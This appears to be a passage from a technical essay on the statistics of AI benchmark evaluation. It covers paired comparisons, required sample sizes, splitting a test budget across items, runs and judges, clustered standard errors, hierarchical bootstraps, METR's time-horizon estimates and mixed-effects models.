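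Treating overlapping error bars as evidence of equal performance can hide a decline. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's net accuracy on factual questions as slightly below Mythos 5's, "within error bars". The overlap does not establish that the two models are equally accurate. If both answered the same questions, a test of the question-by-question differences might detect a drop that is not apparent from the separate error bars. Anthropic also says in the card that one effort setting "matches" another within the confidence interval on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. The scores are 1,686 and 1,694 Elo, a gap that would hardly matter even if it were real.

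Elo is a rating calculated from pairwise comparisons. On AA-3D, Fable 5.2's interval starts at 1,246 and second-placed Claude Sonnet 5.5's ends at 1,232. Requiring that intervals not overlap is stricter than a significance test, provided the intervals allow for the choice of tasks. A leaderboard can collect thousands of comparisons on only 55 tasks. Fable's 67-point lead means its scene should win about 60% of comparisons with Sonnet's. In the worst case, where the same model wins every comparison on a given task, a 60% win rate over 55 tasks would have a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, and an even match would be plausible. The real uncertainty is probably smaller.

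EconoTimes also points out that the leaderboard doesn't show when Fable's evaluation ran. Readers therefore can't check whether the competing models had the same test setup.

### Neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated how many items a benchmark would need to support the gaps that leaderboards display. Let δ be the gap between two models and σ_D the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on a single item. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the 5% level, a paired test needs

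N* = (2.80 σ_D/δ)²

items, where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the 80% chance. Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if the benchmark has fewer than N* items.

The main example is the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. When Kotawala treated the questions as independent, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were unresolved. Six were unresolved after Kotawala grouped the questions by their 14 subjects and multiplied N* by the design effect.

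The intraclass correlations were tiny, with a median of 0.001. But subjects average about 859 questions each, so even a correlation of 0.036 gives a design effect of more than 30. The correlation was 0.036 for the models ranked fourth and fifth, which were 6.6 points apart. Accounting for clustering by subject raised the number of questions needed to resolve their gap from 432 to 13,621, because much of the gap came from particular subjects.

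An unresolved gap may still be statistically significant. By Kotawala's numbers, the fourth and fifth models are about 2.6 standard errors apart even after the adjustment, which is significant at the 5% level. "Unresolved" means only that a benchmark of this size would miss a gap this large more than 20% of the time.

The choice between four and six depends on the claim. If the claim covers only the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a repeat of the study would keep those subjects, and four is the better answer. Six applies to a claim about academic subjects in general, for which the study has just 14 units. Kotawala also tried other groupings, which left between five and nine gaps unresolved. Nine came from grouping questions by difficulty, measured by the ten models' own scores. A repeat of the study would not sample new difficulty levels, so that result is little help in drawing conclusions about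 new questions.

Kotawala compared every pair of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four older benchmarks. Of the 40 score gaps, 11 were unresolved, including every gap of up to 2 points and none above 5. Correcting for the 40 comparisons raised the number of unresolved gaps to 14.

### Scores on a fixed benchmark

A developer might reply that a system card only describes how a model performed on particular benchmarks and makes no claim about other tasks. That is a good defence as long as the text makes no broader claims. Kotawala similarly writes that the gap between two models on a particular set of benchmark items is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test. This is true once the models' success rates on those items are known, but a few runs only estimate those rates, so an error bar for run-to-run noise is still useful.

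Anthropic's results for Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks that require software tools, allow a reader to calculate the standard error for either claim. Fable 5.1 attempted each task three times and succeeded in 77.8% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 81.5% of the tasks and all three times on 73.1%. So it always solved 79 tasks, never solved 20, and had mixed results on nine. From these counts:

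| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Same 108 tasks, run-to-run noise only | 0.9 points |
| All 324 attempts treated as independent | 2.3 points |
| New tasks, with the 108 tasks as units | 3.8 points |

The middle figure is wrong for both claims. Opus 5 scored 80.6%, only about 1.8 standard errors above Fable 5.1 even on these same tasks. The card does not claim that either model is better at using tools.

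Reports can overstate certainty when they draw conclusions about a model's ability from its benchmark results. FrontierSWE is a set of 34 very long engineering tasks, with five trials each. Anthropic concludes from it that Fable 5.1 "leads on breadth and consistency", partly because the model had the lowest rate of outright failure, at 5% of trials against 6% for Opus 5. With 170 trials per model, that is a difference of one to three trials. Anthropic's other evidence is better because it counts tasks instead of trials. Fable 5.1 had the highest score on 22 of the 33 tasks with results for every model, so it beat Opus 5 on at least 22. A sign test gives a p-value of at most 0.08, meaning that a fair coin would produce a count at least this lopsided no more than 8% of the time. This suggests, but does not establish, that Fable 5.1 leads on similar tasks.

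A claim can also be much broader than its evidence even when the report discloses that evidence. In a summary of its tests of Mythos 5.2, the evaluator METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR states in the next line that this conclusion rests primarily on one task, a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. One task is a single replicate for a claim about verifiable tasks, however well the model does on it. METR presents the conclusion as a belief and gives its basis, so readers can judge it. They could not do so from a news story that repeated only the conclusion.

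### Error bars that are too wide

Some reported intervals exaggerate the uncertainty. NIST found that the usual error bar is too wide when the claim covers only the benchmark's own questions. A related mistake in comparing models is to treat two sets of scores as separate samples when both models answered the same items. For the 40 gaps on older benchmarks, Kotawala found that a formula for separate samples typically requires 2.15 times as many items as a paired test.

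Evaluators can underestimate how many items they need to compare two models when they adjust for ρ, the correlation between the models' scores on the same item. They might take the number of items from a standard calculator for separate samples and multiply it by 1 − ρ. This gives the wrong result for three of the five formulas and programs that Kotawala tried, because those three allow for the variance of only one model. In an example with scores of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 items when the correct number is 1,028.

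Wide error bars make it easier to dismiss real changes. For example, a developer could release a model that refuses fewer harmful requests than its predecessor and describe the drop as noise.

### Questions to ask about a reported interval

1. Does the claim cover only these items, or others like them?
2. How many distinct items are there, and how many sources do they come from?
3. Is the plus-or-minus figure a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval?
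4. Is the standard error close to √(p(1 − p)/n), with n equal to the total number of responses? If so, the evaluator has probably counted runs as items.
5. Would the interval shrink towards zero if the evaluator reran the same items forever? If so, it leaves out the choice of items.
6. Which wording, judge, harness and trained model stayed the same throughout, and does the claim extend to others?
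7. When two models faced the same items, is there an interval for the difference between them, or only one for each model?
8. How many other comparisons could the report have highlighted instead?
9. Does the headline or abstract make a wider claim than the one the interval was calculated for?

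## How should a test budget be divided among sources, items, prompts, judges and runs?

Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 fifteen times on each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the small number of tasks limited what the score could show about new tasks. An evaluator still planning a test can split the budget differently. A thousand responses could come from ten runs of 100 items, one run of 1,000 items, or one run of 100 items in ten wordings each. The best split depends on how much variance each kind of repetition adds and how much it costs.

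### A pilot, then a projection

Psychologists faced the same problem with exams that have several questions and several examiners. In their method, generalizability theory, the evaluator first runs a small pilot that varies everything at once, and uses it to estimate how much variance comes from items, wordings, judges and so on. A formula then converts those estimates into a projected standard error for any design, including untried ones. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, credits the projection step to Lee Cronbach and colleagues (1972).

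In a simplified version, the test has k items from S sources. Every item appears in v wordings, the model answers each wording r times, and j judges score every answer. The variance of the average score is

β²/S + τ²/k + ω²/v + λ²/j + γ²/(kv) + δ²/(kj) + σ²/(kvr).

| Term | What varies | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| β²/S | Some sources are harder than others | More sources |
| τ²/k | Some items are harder than others from the same source | More items |
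| ω²/v | A wording raises or lowers all the scores | More wordings |
| λ²/j | A judge is strict or lenient about everything | More judges |
| γ²/(kv) | A wording helps on some items and hurts on others | More items or wordings |
| δ²/(kj) | A judge is strict about some items and lenient about others | More items or judges |
| σ²/(kvr) | The model answers differently from run to run | More items, wordings or runs |

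The square root of the sum is the projected standard error. The formula leaves out some smaller effects, such as a judge being stricter under one wording. An evaluator can drop the term for anything held fixed in the claim, such as λ²/j when the claim is about scores from one named judge.

Runs appear only in the last term, so adding more of them is often the least useful way to use the budget. Kishore shows this with simulated scores for language learners' writing, using a reliability coefficient that ranges from 0 to 1. One call to one judge gives 0.74. Calling the same judge five times with the same prompt raises it only to 0.78, but four calls spread over two prompts and two judges raise it to 0.88. Kishore built large disagreements between judges into the data, so the numbers illustrate the arithmetic but aren't evidence about real judges.

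The pilot still needs at least two runs per item, to separate luck from real differences between items. It should also test every item with every wording and every judge, so that the evaluator can separate the effects of items, wordings and judges.

The final test doesn't have to do that. If the evaluator randomly assigns one wording and one judge to each item, using each wording and each judge equally often, the ω²/v and λ²/j terms stay just as small, and each item needs only one response and one verdict. When the test compares two models, both should get the same wording of each item, and the same judge should grade both answers.

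### The best number of runs per item

Suppose each item costs an amount a to write and check, and each run costs b. To keep the calculation simple, let every item have its own source, one wording and one judge. A test with k items and r runs of each costs k(a + br), and the variance of its average is (τ² + σ²/r)/k. Multiplying the two removes k and leaves

(a + br)(τ² + σ²/r) = aτ² + bσ² + brτ² + aσ²/r.

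For any given budget, the design with the smallest product has the smallest variance. Only the last two terms depend on r. One rises with r and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

r = √[(a/b) × (σ²/τ²)].

If an item costs as much as 100 runs and the two variances are equal, the best number of runs per item is ten. Five or twenty runs would give only about 4% more variance for the same money, but a single run would give 67% more, because the evaluator would be paying for expensive items and learning little from each.

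The best number of runs per item falls quickly when many models share the same items. With 25 models, each model's share of the cost of writing an item equals the cost of four runs, and the formula gives two runs per model instead of ten. The best number also falls when runs are expensive, as they are for agents that work for hours. If the evaluator still has unused items, a is close to zero and one run of each item is best. Once those items run out, any remaining money can go only to more runs, wordings or judges.

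The best number of runs per item falls as the intraclass correlation ρ rises, because σ²/τ² equals (1 − ρ)/ρ. On the code benchmark mentioned earlier, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. If an item takes as much of the budget as 100 runs, the best number of runs per item would be eight at the low end of that range and two at the high end.

### The 10,000 responses, redesigned

The evaluation with 10,000 responses used 50 sources and had a standard error of 3.05 points for new sources. Using the same variances (0.04 between sources, 0.02 between clones, 0.01 between paraphrases and 0.18 between runs), these are the projections for some other designs:

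| Design | Responses | Standard error for new sources |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sources, 4 clones each, 5 paraphrases, 10 runs | 10,000 | 3.05 points |
| 50 sources, 40 clones each, 1 run | 2,000 | 3.01 points |
| 200 sources, 10 clones each, 1 run | 2,000 | 1.75 points |
| 1,000 sources, 1 item each, 2 runs | 2,000 | 1.26 points |
| 2,000 sources, 1 item each, 1 run | 2,000 | 1.12 points |

With one item from each of 1,000 sources, one wording per item and two runs, the variance is 0.07/1,000 + 0.18/2,000, or 0.00016. This design uses a fifth as many responses as the original and cuts the standard error by more than half. It provides as much evidence about new sources as 1,563 independent responses, compared with 269 for the original. Using 2,000 sources once each would be slightly more precise, but the second run lets the evaluator measure run-to-run noise and also report an error bar for these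 particular items.

The developer in that example had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 52%. A measured score of 50% would now be 1.6 standard errors below that threshold, rather than two-thirds of a standard error, which is better but still not conclusive evidence that the model's true score is below 52%.

Counting only responses understates the cost of the new design, which requires writing 950 more scenario templates. If a template costs as much as 100 runs, and software produces clones and paraphrases for free, the original test costs as much as 15,000 runs and the one with 1,000 sources costs as much as 102,000. For the original price, the best plan is about 122 templates with 23 responses each, using a new clone and a new wording for every response, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points. Running one clone of each template 23 times would cost the same but give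 a standard error of 2.5 points.

### Messing's safety test: mostly a matter of judges

Messing has applied the two steps to real evaluations. The error model writes each score as a sum of effects:

score = mean + item + wording + temperature + judge + interactions + remainder.

The interactions are item by wording, item by temperature, wording by temperature, item by judge and wording by judge. Messing treats items and wordings as random samples because the evaluator could have drawn others. Temperature and judge are fixed choices, so their shares measure how much the result depends on which ones the evaluator chose.

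One of the evaluations is AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by MLCommons, one of the two organisations where Messing works. Four models each answered 36 hazardous prompts, which gave 141 responses after Messing dropped three. Three language models judged whether each response was safe, using five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures. Each judge repeated every combination eight times. The resulting 50,760 verdicts cost about $12.

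Item-by-judge effects accounted for 43.9% of the variance, the largest share. The judges agreed on the overall rate of safe responses but disagreed about which ones were safe. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. Item-by-judge effects stayed among the two largest components whichever judge Messing left out, so no single judge was responsible. The judges' disagreements partly cancel over many responses, so doubling the items would lower the variance of the average by 38.7%, the largest gain from any single change. Using one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance.

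Messing also projected the standard error and cost of 360 designs. Compared with one prompt and one judge on all 141 items, the best designs at the same cost would use fewer items and more judges, and would lower the standard error by 9%. Three prompts and three judges on all the items would lower it by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using all five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would lower it by only a further 3%, at 120 times the original cost.

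These projections are for new items like the 141, but those items are not independent. They come from 36 prompts, most of them answered by all four models, and the error model has no term for items that share a prompt. If one prompt tends to produce borderline answers from every model, the projected standard error for new hazardous prompts is too small. Judging costs only $12, so extra money may be better spent on writing more prompts.

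### MMLU: mostly a matter of items

The balance was very different on MMLU, where a program checks the answers. Messing gave three models 200 of its questions, again with five wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats. Items accounted for 43.4% of the variance and prompts for 0.5%.

Messing used these results to simulate three ways of dividing the same budget. The first ran each question three times in one wording, which wasted two-thirds of the calls because the repeats added very little. The second ran each question once in one wording. The third followed the projections, adding questions until none were left and then adding wordings. This roughly halved the typical error.

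Some of that gain depends on the pool having only 200 questions. Once a test had used them all, only new wordings could improve it, so the plans with a single wording stopped getting better. MMLU has thousands of other questions, and an evaluator who wants to know how a model does on questions of this kind should use more of those before adding a fifth wording.

Messing also checked how often the usual 95% interval, computed from a single configuration, contained the average over all configurations. It did so 93% of the time on MMLU, 80% on the safety test, and 49% when language models rated the political leaning of texts from 1 to 5. Much of the variation in those ratings came from the choice of judge, and the spread between items doesn't measure that variation.

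An evaluator who chooses among configurations after seeing the results can exploit the same variation. In a simulation based on the ratings of political leaning, a developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best one gained 0.26 points on the five-point scale without any real improvement. Averaging over five prompts and three judges cut that gain by 46%, while using eight prompts and one judge cut it by only 12%.

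### How far to trust a pilot

Messing suggests at least 30 items, two wordings and three runs, or 180 calls, to find out which component is largest. Usable estimates of the components need at least three wordings and five runs, and the evaluator should have a second judge score some of the items.

A pilot of this size gives a rough guide. For the texts on politics, Messing compared a $16 pilot of 4,050 calls with the full study of 54,000. The pilot's projected variance was within 6% of the full study's when judges compared texts in pairs, but 25.5% too low when they rated each text from 1 to 5. The pilot correctly identified the largest variance component in both cases. But its 30 items were a subset of the full study's 150, so a pilot on separate items would probably do worse.

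Variance estimates also transfer badly between setups. In simulations, projecting from one model to another with a different amount of noise gave variances that were wrong by 55% to 154%, although the projection ranked the wrong change first in only 9% to 13% of cases. Differences between items within a category made up 72% of the variance when judges gave ratings but 13% when they compared pairs, so a pilot with ratings would be a poor basis for planning a test with pairwise comparisons.

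Variance components with few levels are the hardest to estimate. Kishore's simulation had three judges, and the estimated variance in their strictness was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An evaluator with so few judges shouldn't put much trust in a standard error that depends on this estimate, but can still use the projection to decide whether to add another judge, which costs more than adding a prompt wording.

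No pilot of this kind can detect a bias that all the judges share.

### Planning the number of sources

A team that already has a benchmark may be able to skip the pilot. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier results could predict how much precision a team loses by drawing its items from fewer sources. One test used GSM-Symbolic, the school mathematics templates, and a small open model specialised in mathematics. Every design had 100 problems, and Qiu drew each one 1,000 times to see how much the score varied:

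| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | How often the usual 95% interval held the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The usual interval had about the same width in every row, so the evaluator could not have told from it that the last design was more than three times less precise.

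Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from variants of 15 other questions. By the ordinary design effect, ten variants per template should then multiply the standard deviation by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8, but the measured ratio was 3.5. The difference arose because the design with 100 templates used 100 of the 250 available, which made its score an unusually stable estimate of the score on the whole pool. When Qiu multiplied the source term by one minus the share of sources used, as in the formula from Abadie and colleagues, the predicted ratio was 3.49 and the measured ratio was 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions, and single predictions were off by up to 16%.

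That correction applies only to claims about the pool. For claims about new templates, the standard error with 100 templates is about 3.4 points, not 2.7, and the correct factor is 2.8.

For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used public results instead of a pilot. The benchmark's 500 bug-fixing tasks come from only 12 repositories, but tasks from one repository are much less alike than variants of one template, with a median ρ of 0.034. Results from ten earlier submissions predicted the loss of precision to within 3% for a typical submission among the other 119, provided that the test covered at least two repositories. Results from three submissions predicted it nearly as well. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Five tasks from each of eight repositories gave slightly more precision than 40 random tasks, because they covered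 most of the repositories evenly.

Choosing repositories with equal probability made coverage even, but it gave the small ones too much weight and lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points relative to the full benchmark. A standard error doesn't include this bias. The evaluator can correct for it by weighting the results, or avoid it by drawing tasks from each repository in proportion to its size.

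Qiu recommends using at least 15 sources in a pilot. With six source questions, the GSM-Symbolic predictions ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. With 15, they ranged from 11% too low to 16% too high. The pilot must not share sources with the evaluation it predicts. Qiu first split the data by template, which put many of the same original questions on both sides because several templates can come from one question. After Qiu corrected this, the result was nearly the same for average accuracy but worse for pass@16.

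The pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in one evaluation, so it isn't worth running for a single evaluation. It becomes worthwhile when a team tests dozens of checkpoints on the same benchmark, and by then the earlier evaluations can serve as the pilot. Qiu also cautions that ρ is specific to a model and benchmark. It ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 among the SWE-bench submissions, so each team should re-estimate it from its own results.

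### Comparing two models on the same items

Runs have had the lowest priority in almost every budget so far. They matter much more in a paired comparison, where two models answer the same items and the evaluator analyses the difference between their scores on each item.

Let τ²_A and τ²_B be the variances of the two models' true success rates across items, and let C be the covariance between those rates. With k items and r runs per model, the variance of the difference in average scores is

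(τ²_A + τ²_B − 2C)/k + (σ²_A + σ²_B)/(kr).

Pairing removes 2C from the item term but leaves the run term unchanged, because the two models' random variation between runs on an item is independent. The more similar the models are, the larger the share of the remaining variance that comes from runs, and the evaluator can make that part as small as they like by adding reruns.

Take two models whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, with a correlation of 0.9 between their rates on the same items. With 100 items per model, the standard errors of the difference in points are:

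| Runs per item | 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model gets its own 100 items | 7.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Both models get the same 100 items | 5.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Pairing alone or ten runs alone reduces the standard error moderately, but together they cut it by more than two-thirds. With one run per item, the evaluator would need 700 shared items to get the same precision, so here ten runs on each item are equivalent to having seven times as many items. For estimating one model's score, ten runs were equivalent to having only two and a half times as many. The ratio of run variance to item variance is 20 for the difference between models and 2 for a single score, so the formula for the best number of runs gives about three times as many for a comparison.

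Wang found, across more than 100,000 pairs of models, that runs usually contribute more noise than items to such comparisons. Wang's explanation is that language models learn from similar data by similar methods, so the same questions tend to be hard for two models with about the same overall accuracy. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from runs.

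HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, has 164 problems. Wang estimates that when two models each solve about half of them, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different if the evaluator runs each model once and compares only the overall scores. Pairing the two models' results on each problem lowers that threshold to 8 points, as does averaging over many runs without pairing. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

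The gain can be larger for two versions of one model. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, testing them on SWE-bench Verified as they progressed. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from attempting each task once. With one attempt per task, the gap between the two training runs was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging each task's results over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. That is strong evidence that the models from one training run were better than those from the other at tasks like these. It is weak evidence about the two training methods, because each method had only one training run.

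Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published averages. When two similar models each answer every item once, the standard error of their difference is usually close to the standard error of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/k), where p is the score and k is the number of items. On 500 tasks with scores around 60%, that is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.3 points isn't significant.

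Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, and the balance can reverse at low temperatures, as it did on CRUXEval. The analysis also does not correct for items that share a source. Pairing cancels the difficulty a repository poses for both models, but one model may have an advantage on that repository that affects its results on every bug from it. In that case the comparison needs more repositories, and reruns cannot replace them.

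## How should nested results be analysed?

When a model is run several times on each bug from a dozen repositories, the runs are nested within bugs and the bugs within repositories. The simplest sound analysis averages the runs for each bug, then the bugs for each repository, and does statistics on the dozen repository averages. More elaborate methods keep the run and bug scores, which helps when repositories contribute different numbers of bugs or the result isn't a plain average, but they rely on more assumptions.

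### Averaging to the unit

Hurlbert recommended averaging the scores within each experimental unit and analysing only the averages. In the example with 10,000 responses, this gave the correct 3.05 points for new sources. If there are G averages with standard deviation s, the standard error of their mean is s/√G. To compare two models on the same items, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item, then averages the differences within each source.

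The units have to be independent draws from the population the claim is about, and the sample has to include enough of them. Scores within a unit can be correlated in any way, across any number of nested layers.

Averaging gives every unit the same weight, which can change the score itself. Suppose a model fixes 80% of the 50 bugs from one large repository and 50% of the 10 bugs from each of five small ones. It fixed 65% of all the bugs, but its average over repositories is 55%. The first figure estimates success on a bug picked at random, and the second estimates success in a typical repository. The evaluator has to decide which one the claim is about.

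### The clustered standard error

An evaluator who wants to keep the 65% can use the clustered standard error, which gives every item the same weight but allows for correlation within sources. The formula that Miller recommends for model evaluations can be written as

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²],

where s_ic is the score on item i in cluster c, s̄ is the overall average and n is the number of items. The evaluator adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster, squares each total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If items in a cluster tend to go right or wrong together, their deviations add up and the square is large. If they are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel.

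For example, a model answers three questions on each of four passages and gets half of them right:

| Passage | Scores | Sum of deviations from 0.5 | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | +1.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1, 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | −1.5 | 2.25 |

The squares add up to 5, so the standard error is √5/12, or 18.6 points. Treating the twelve answers as independent would give 14.4 points. Averaging each passage first gives 21.5 points, because the usual standard deviation divides by G − 1, while the formula used here in effect divides by G. Many statistics programs correct for this difference. The correction matters with four clusters but makes no practical difference with hundreds.

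The formula doesn't require an estimate of ρ, and ρ can differ from cluster to cluster. It also works for paired comparisons if the evaluator replaces each score with the difference between the two models' scores. Miller gives an invented example in which one model beats another by 2.7 points on MGSM, a multilingual maths test. If all 2,500 questions are treated as independent, the lead is about 2.1 standard errors even without pairing, so it looks significant. Pairing the results and clustering them by problem gives a standard error of 1.7 points and a 95% interval from −0.7 to 6.1, which includes zero.

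### The hierarchical bootstrap

Some results have no simple formula for their standard error. The evaluator can then use a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates a repeat of the whole study:

1. Draw sources at random with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Within each drawn source, draw items in the same way.
3. Within each drawn item, draw runs in the same way.
4. Recalculate the result from the new data set.

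After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Like the other methods, this one assumes that the sources are independent draws from the population the claim is about.

Resampling at every level makes the confidence interval slightly too wide, because the observed differences between sources already include noise from items and runs. In Miller's example, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 and two runs per item, resampling both items and runs would overstate the standard error by about 12%. Resampling only the top level avoids this.

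### METR's time horizons

METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap for its time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. As METR (2026) explains in a March note on its modelling assumptions, the estimate comes from fitting a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the predicted chance of success is

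1/[1 + (t/h)^β],

where h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

At the time of the note, the suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and models typically attempted each task eight times, for a total of roughly 1,800 attempts per model. METR's bootstrap accounts for this nesting by drawing families first, then tasks, then attempts. The fit also gives less weight to each task in a larger family.

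The resulting intervals are very wide. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to the small number of very long tasks and to the suite being nearly saturated.

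The top of that interval is more than twice as long as any task in the suite, none of which took over 30 hours. Opus 4.6 succeeded at most of the short tasks, so its estimated horizon depended heavily on a few long ones. If a bootstrap sample leaves out the long tasks that the model failed, few failures remain to lower the curve. More attempts at the same tasks would not fix this.

A few tasks can also change the estimate itself. When METR excluded the public tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, five machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

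Changing the task suite has had effects of similar size. METR (2026) reported that when it moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. The evaluation software changed at the same time, so the new tasks may not explain all of the changes.

By May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Adding long tasks addresses the main cause of the wide intervals,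 provided the new tasks don't come from only a few families.

A bootstrap captures only the variation it resamples. METR's bootstrap treated the human completion times as exact, although some tasks had only a few successful human attempts and others had only an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the analysis, which widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is much more certain than any single model's horizon.

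METR also ran the bootstrap separately for each model, so two models' intervals can overlap even when one is clearly better on the tasks they share. To compare them, an evaluator should use the same resampled tasks for both and calculate the ratio of their horizons for each resample.

### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates the variation at each level instead of averaging or resampling it. The simplest kind gives each group its own random intercept, a shift up or down that applies to everything in the group. In defence testing, for example, a system may perform better on some days than others. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that a random intercept can account for these differences while letting testers generalise beyond the few days they observed.

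For a benchmark, a basic mixed model of the chance p that AI model a gets item i right is

log[p/(1 − p)] = α_a + u_i.

Here α_a is the AI model's ability, and u_i is the item's easiness. The evaluator estimates each α_a separately but treats the u_i as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates its spread. A source level would add another random intercept. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) does this when it compares versions of Google's Gemini on 428 items in nine subtests, with one set of random intercepts for items and another for subtests.

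Keller and colleagues used this approach in the NIST report on 22 language models. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were about the same as those from simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The mixed model also estimated how hard each question was. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially difficult for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties. An evaluator can use such results to find questions that may be faulty.

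NIST notes that the narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. The basic equation above, for instance, assumes that an item's difficulty is the same for every AI model and that the models differ only in overall ability.

That assumption can bring pseudoreplication back. Suppose two AI models answer the same 100 items 100 times each, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between the two sets of rates. The correct standard error for their difference on new items is 1.4 points, as in the earlier table on paired comparisons. A linear mixed model with only a random intercept for each item would give about 0.6 points, because it treats all variation that the intercept doesn't explain as independent noise between runs. That includes variation in the gap between the AI models from item to item. Adding a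 random effect for each combination of AI model and item fixes this by letting the gap vary.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which tests how search affects models' answers, among other things, gives each prompt a random intercept to account for repeated observations. This allows for some prompts being harder than others. But if search helps on some prompts and hurts on others, an analysis that supports claims about new prompts also needs a random effect for how much search changes the results on each prompt.

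METR's data show that the form of the curve can matter too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. If attempts were independent given how long each task takes humans, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Their mixed model therefore gives each task its own difficulty and each family a shared effect, and allows correlation between an AI model's attempts at the same task.

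They also dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For several older AI models, the new time horizon estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals, which accounted for the choice of tasks but assumed the shape of the curve. In its own note, METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which was generally within the much wider intervals for those models.

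Evaluators can compare such models by how well they predict held-out results. The held-out data have to consist of whole sources, because a model fitted to nine tasks from a family has an unfair advantage in predicting the tenth. METR held out one family at a time. Nguyen and Fithian held out about a fifth of the 79 families at a time, and in their test the new curves beat the simpler one on all twelve measures of accuracy.

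### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian hierarchical model has the same layers as a mixed model, but it also gives each unknown quantity a prior, which is a probability distribution set before seeing the data. Combining the priors with the data gives a posterior distribution for each quantity, and the middle 95% of that distribution is a 95% credible interval. The interval accounts for uncertainty about the variances, which the simpler methods often treat as known.

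These models are useful when each source has only a few items. Say a model succeeds on half of all tasks, with a variance of 0.04 between sources, and it gets all five tasks from one source right. Taking 100% as its success rate on that source would be rash. A hierarchical model gives the source's own average a weight of about

0.04/(0.04 + 0.21/5) = 0.49,

where 0.21 is the variance of single scores within a source. The estimate is therefore about 74%, between the source's average and the overall one. With 50 tasks from the source, the weight would be about 0.9. Ordinary mixed models pull estimates towards the average in the same way.

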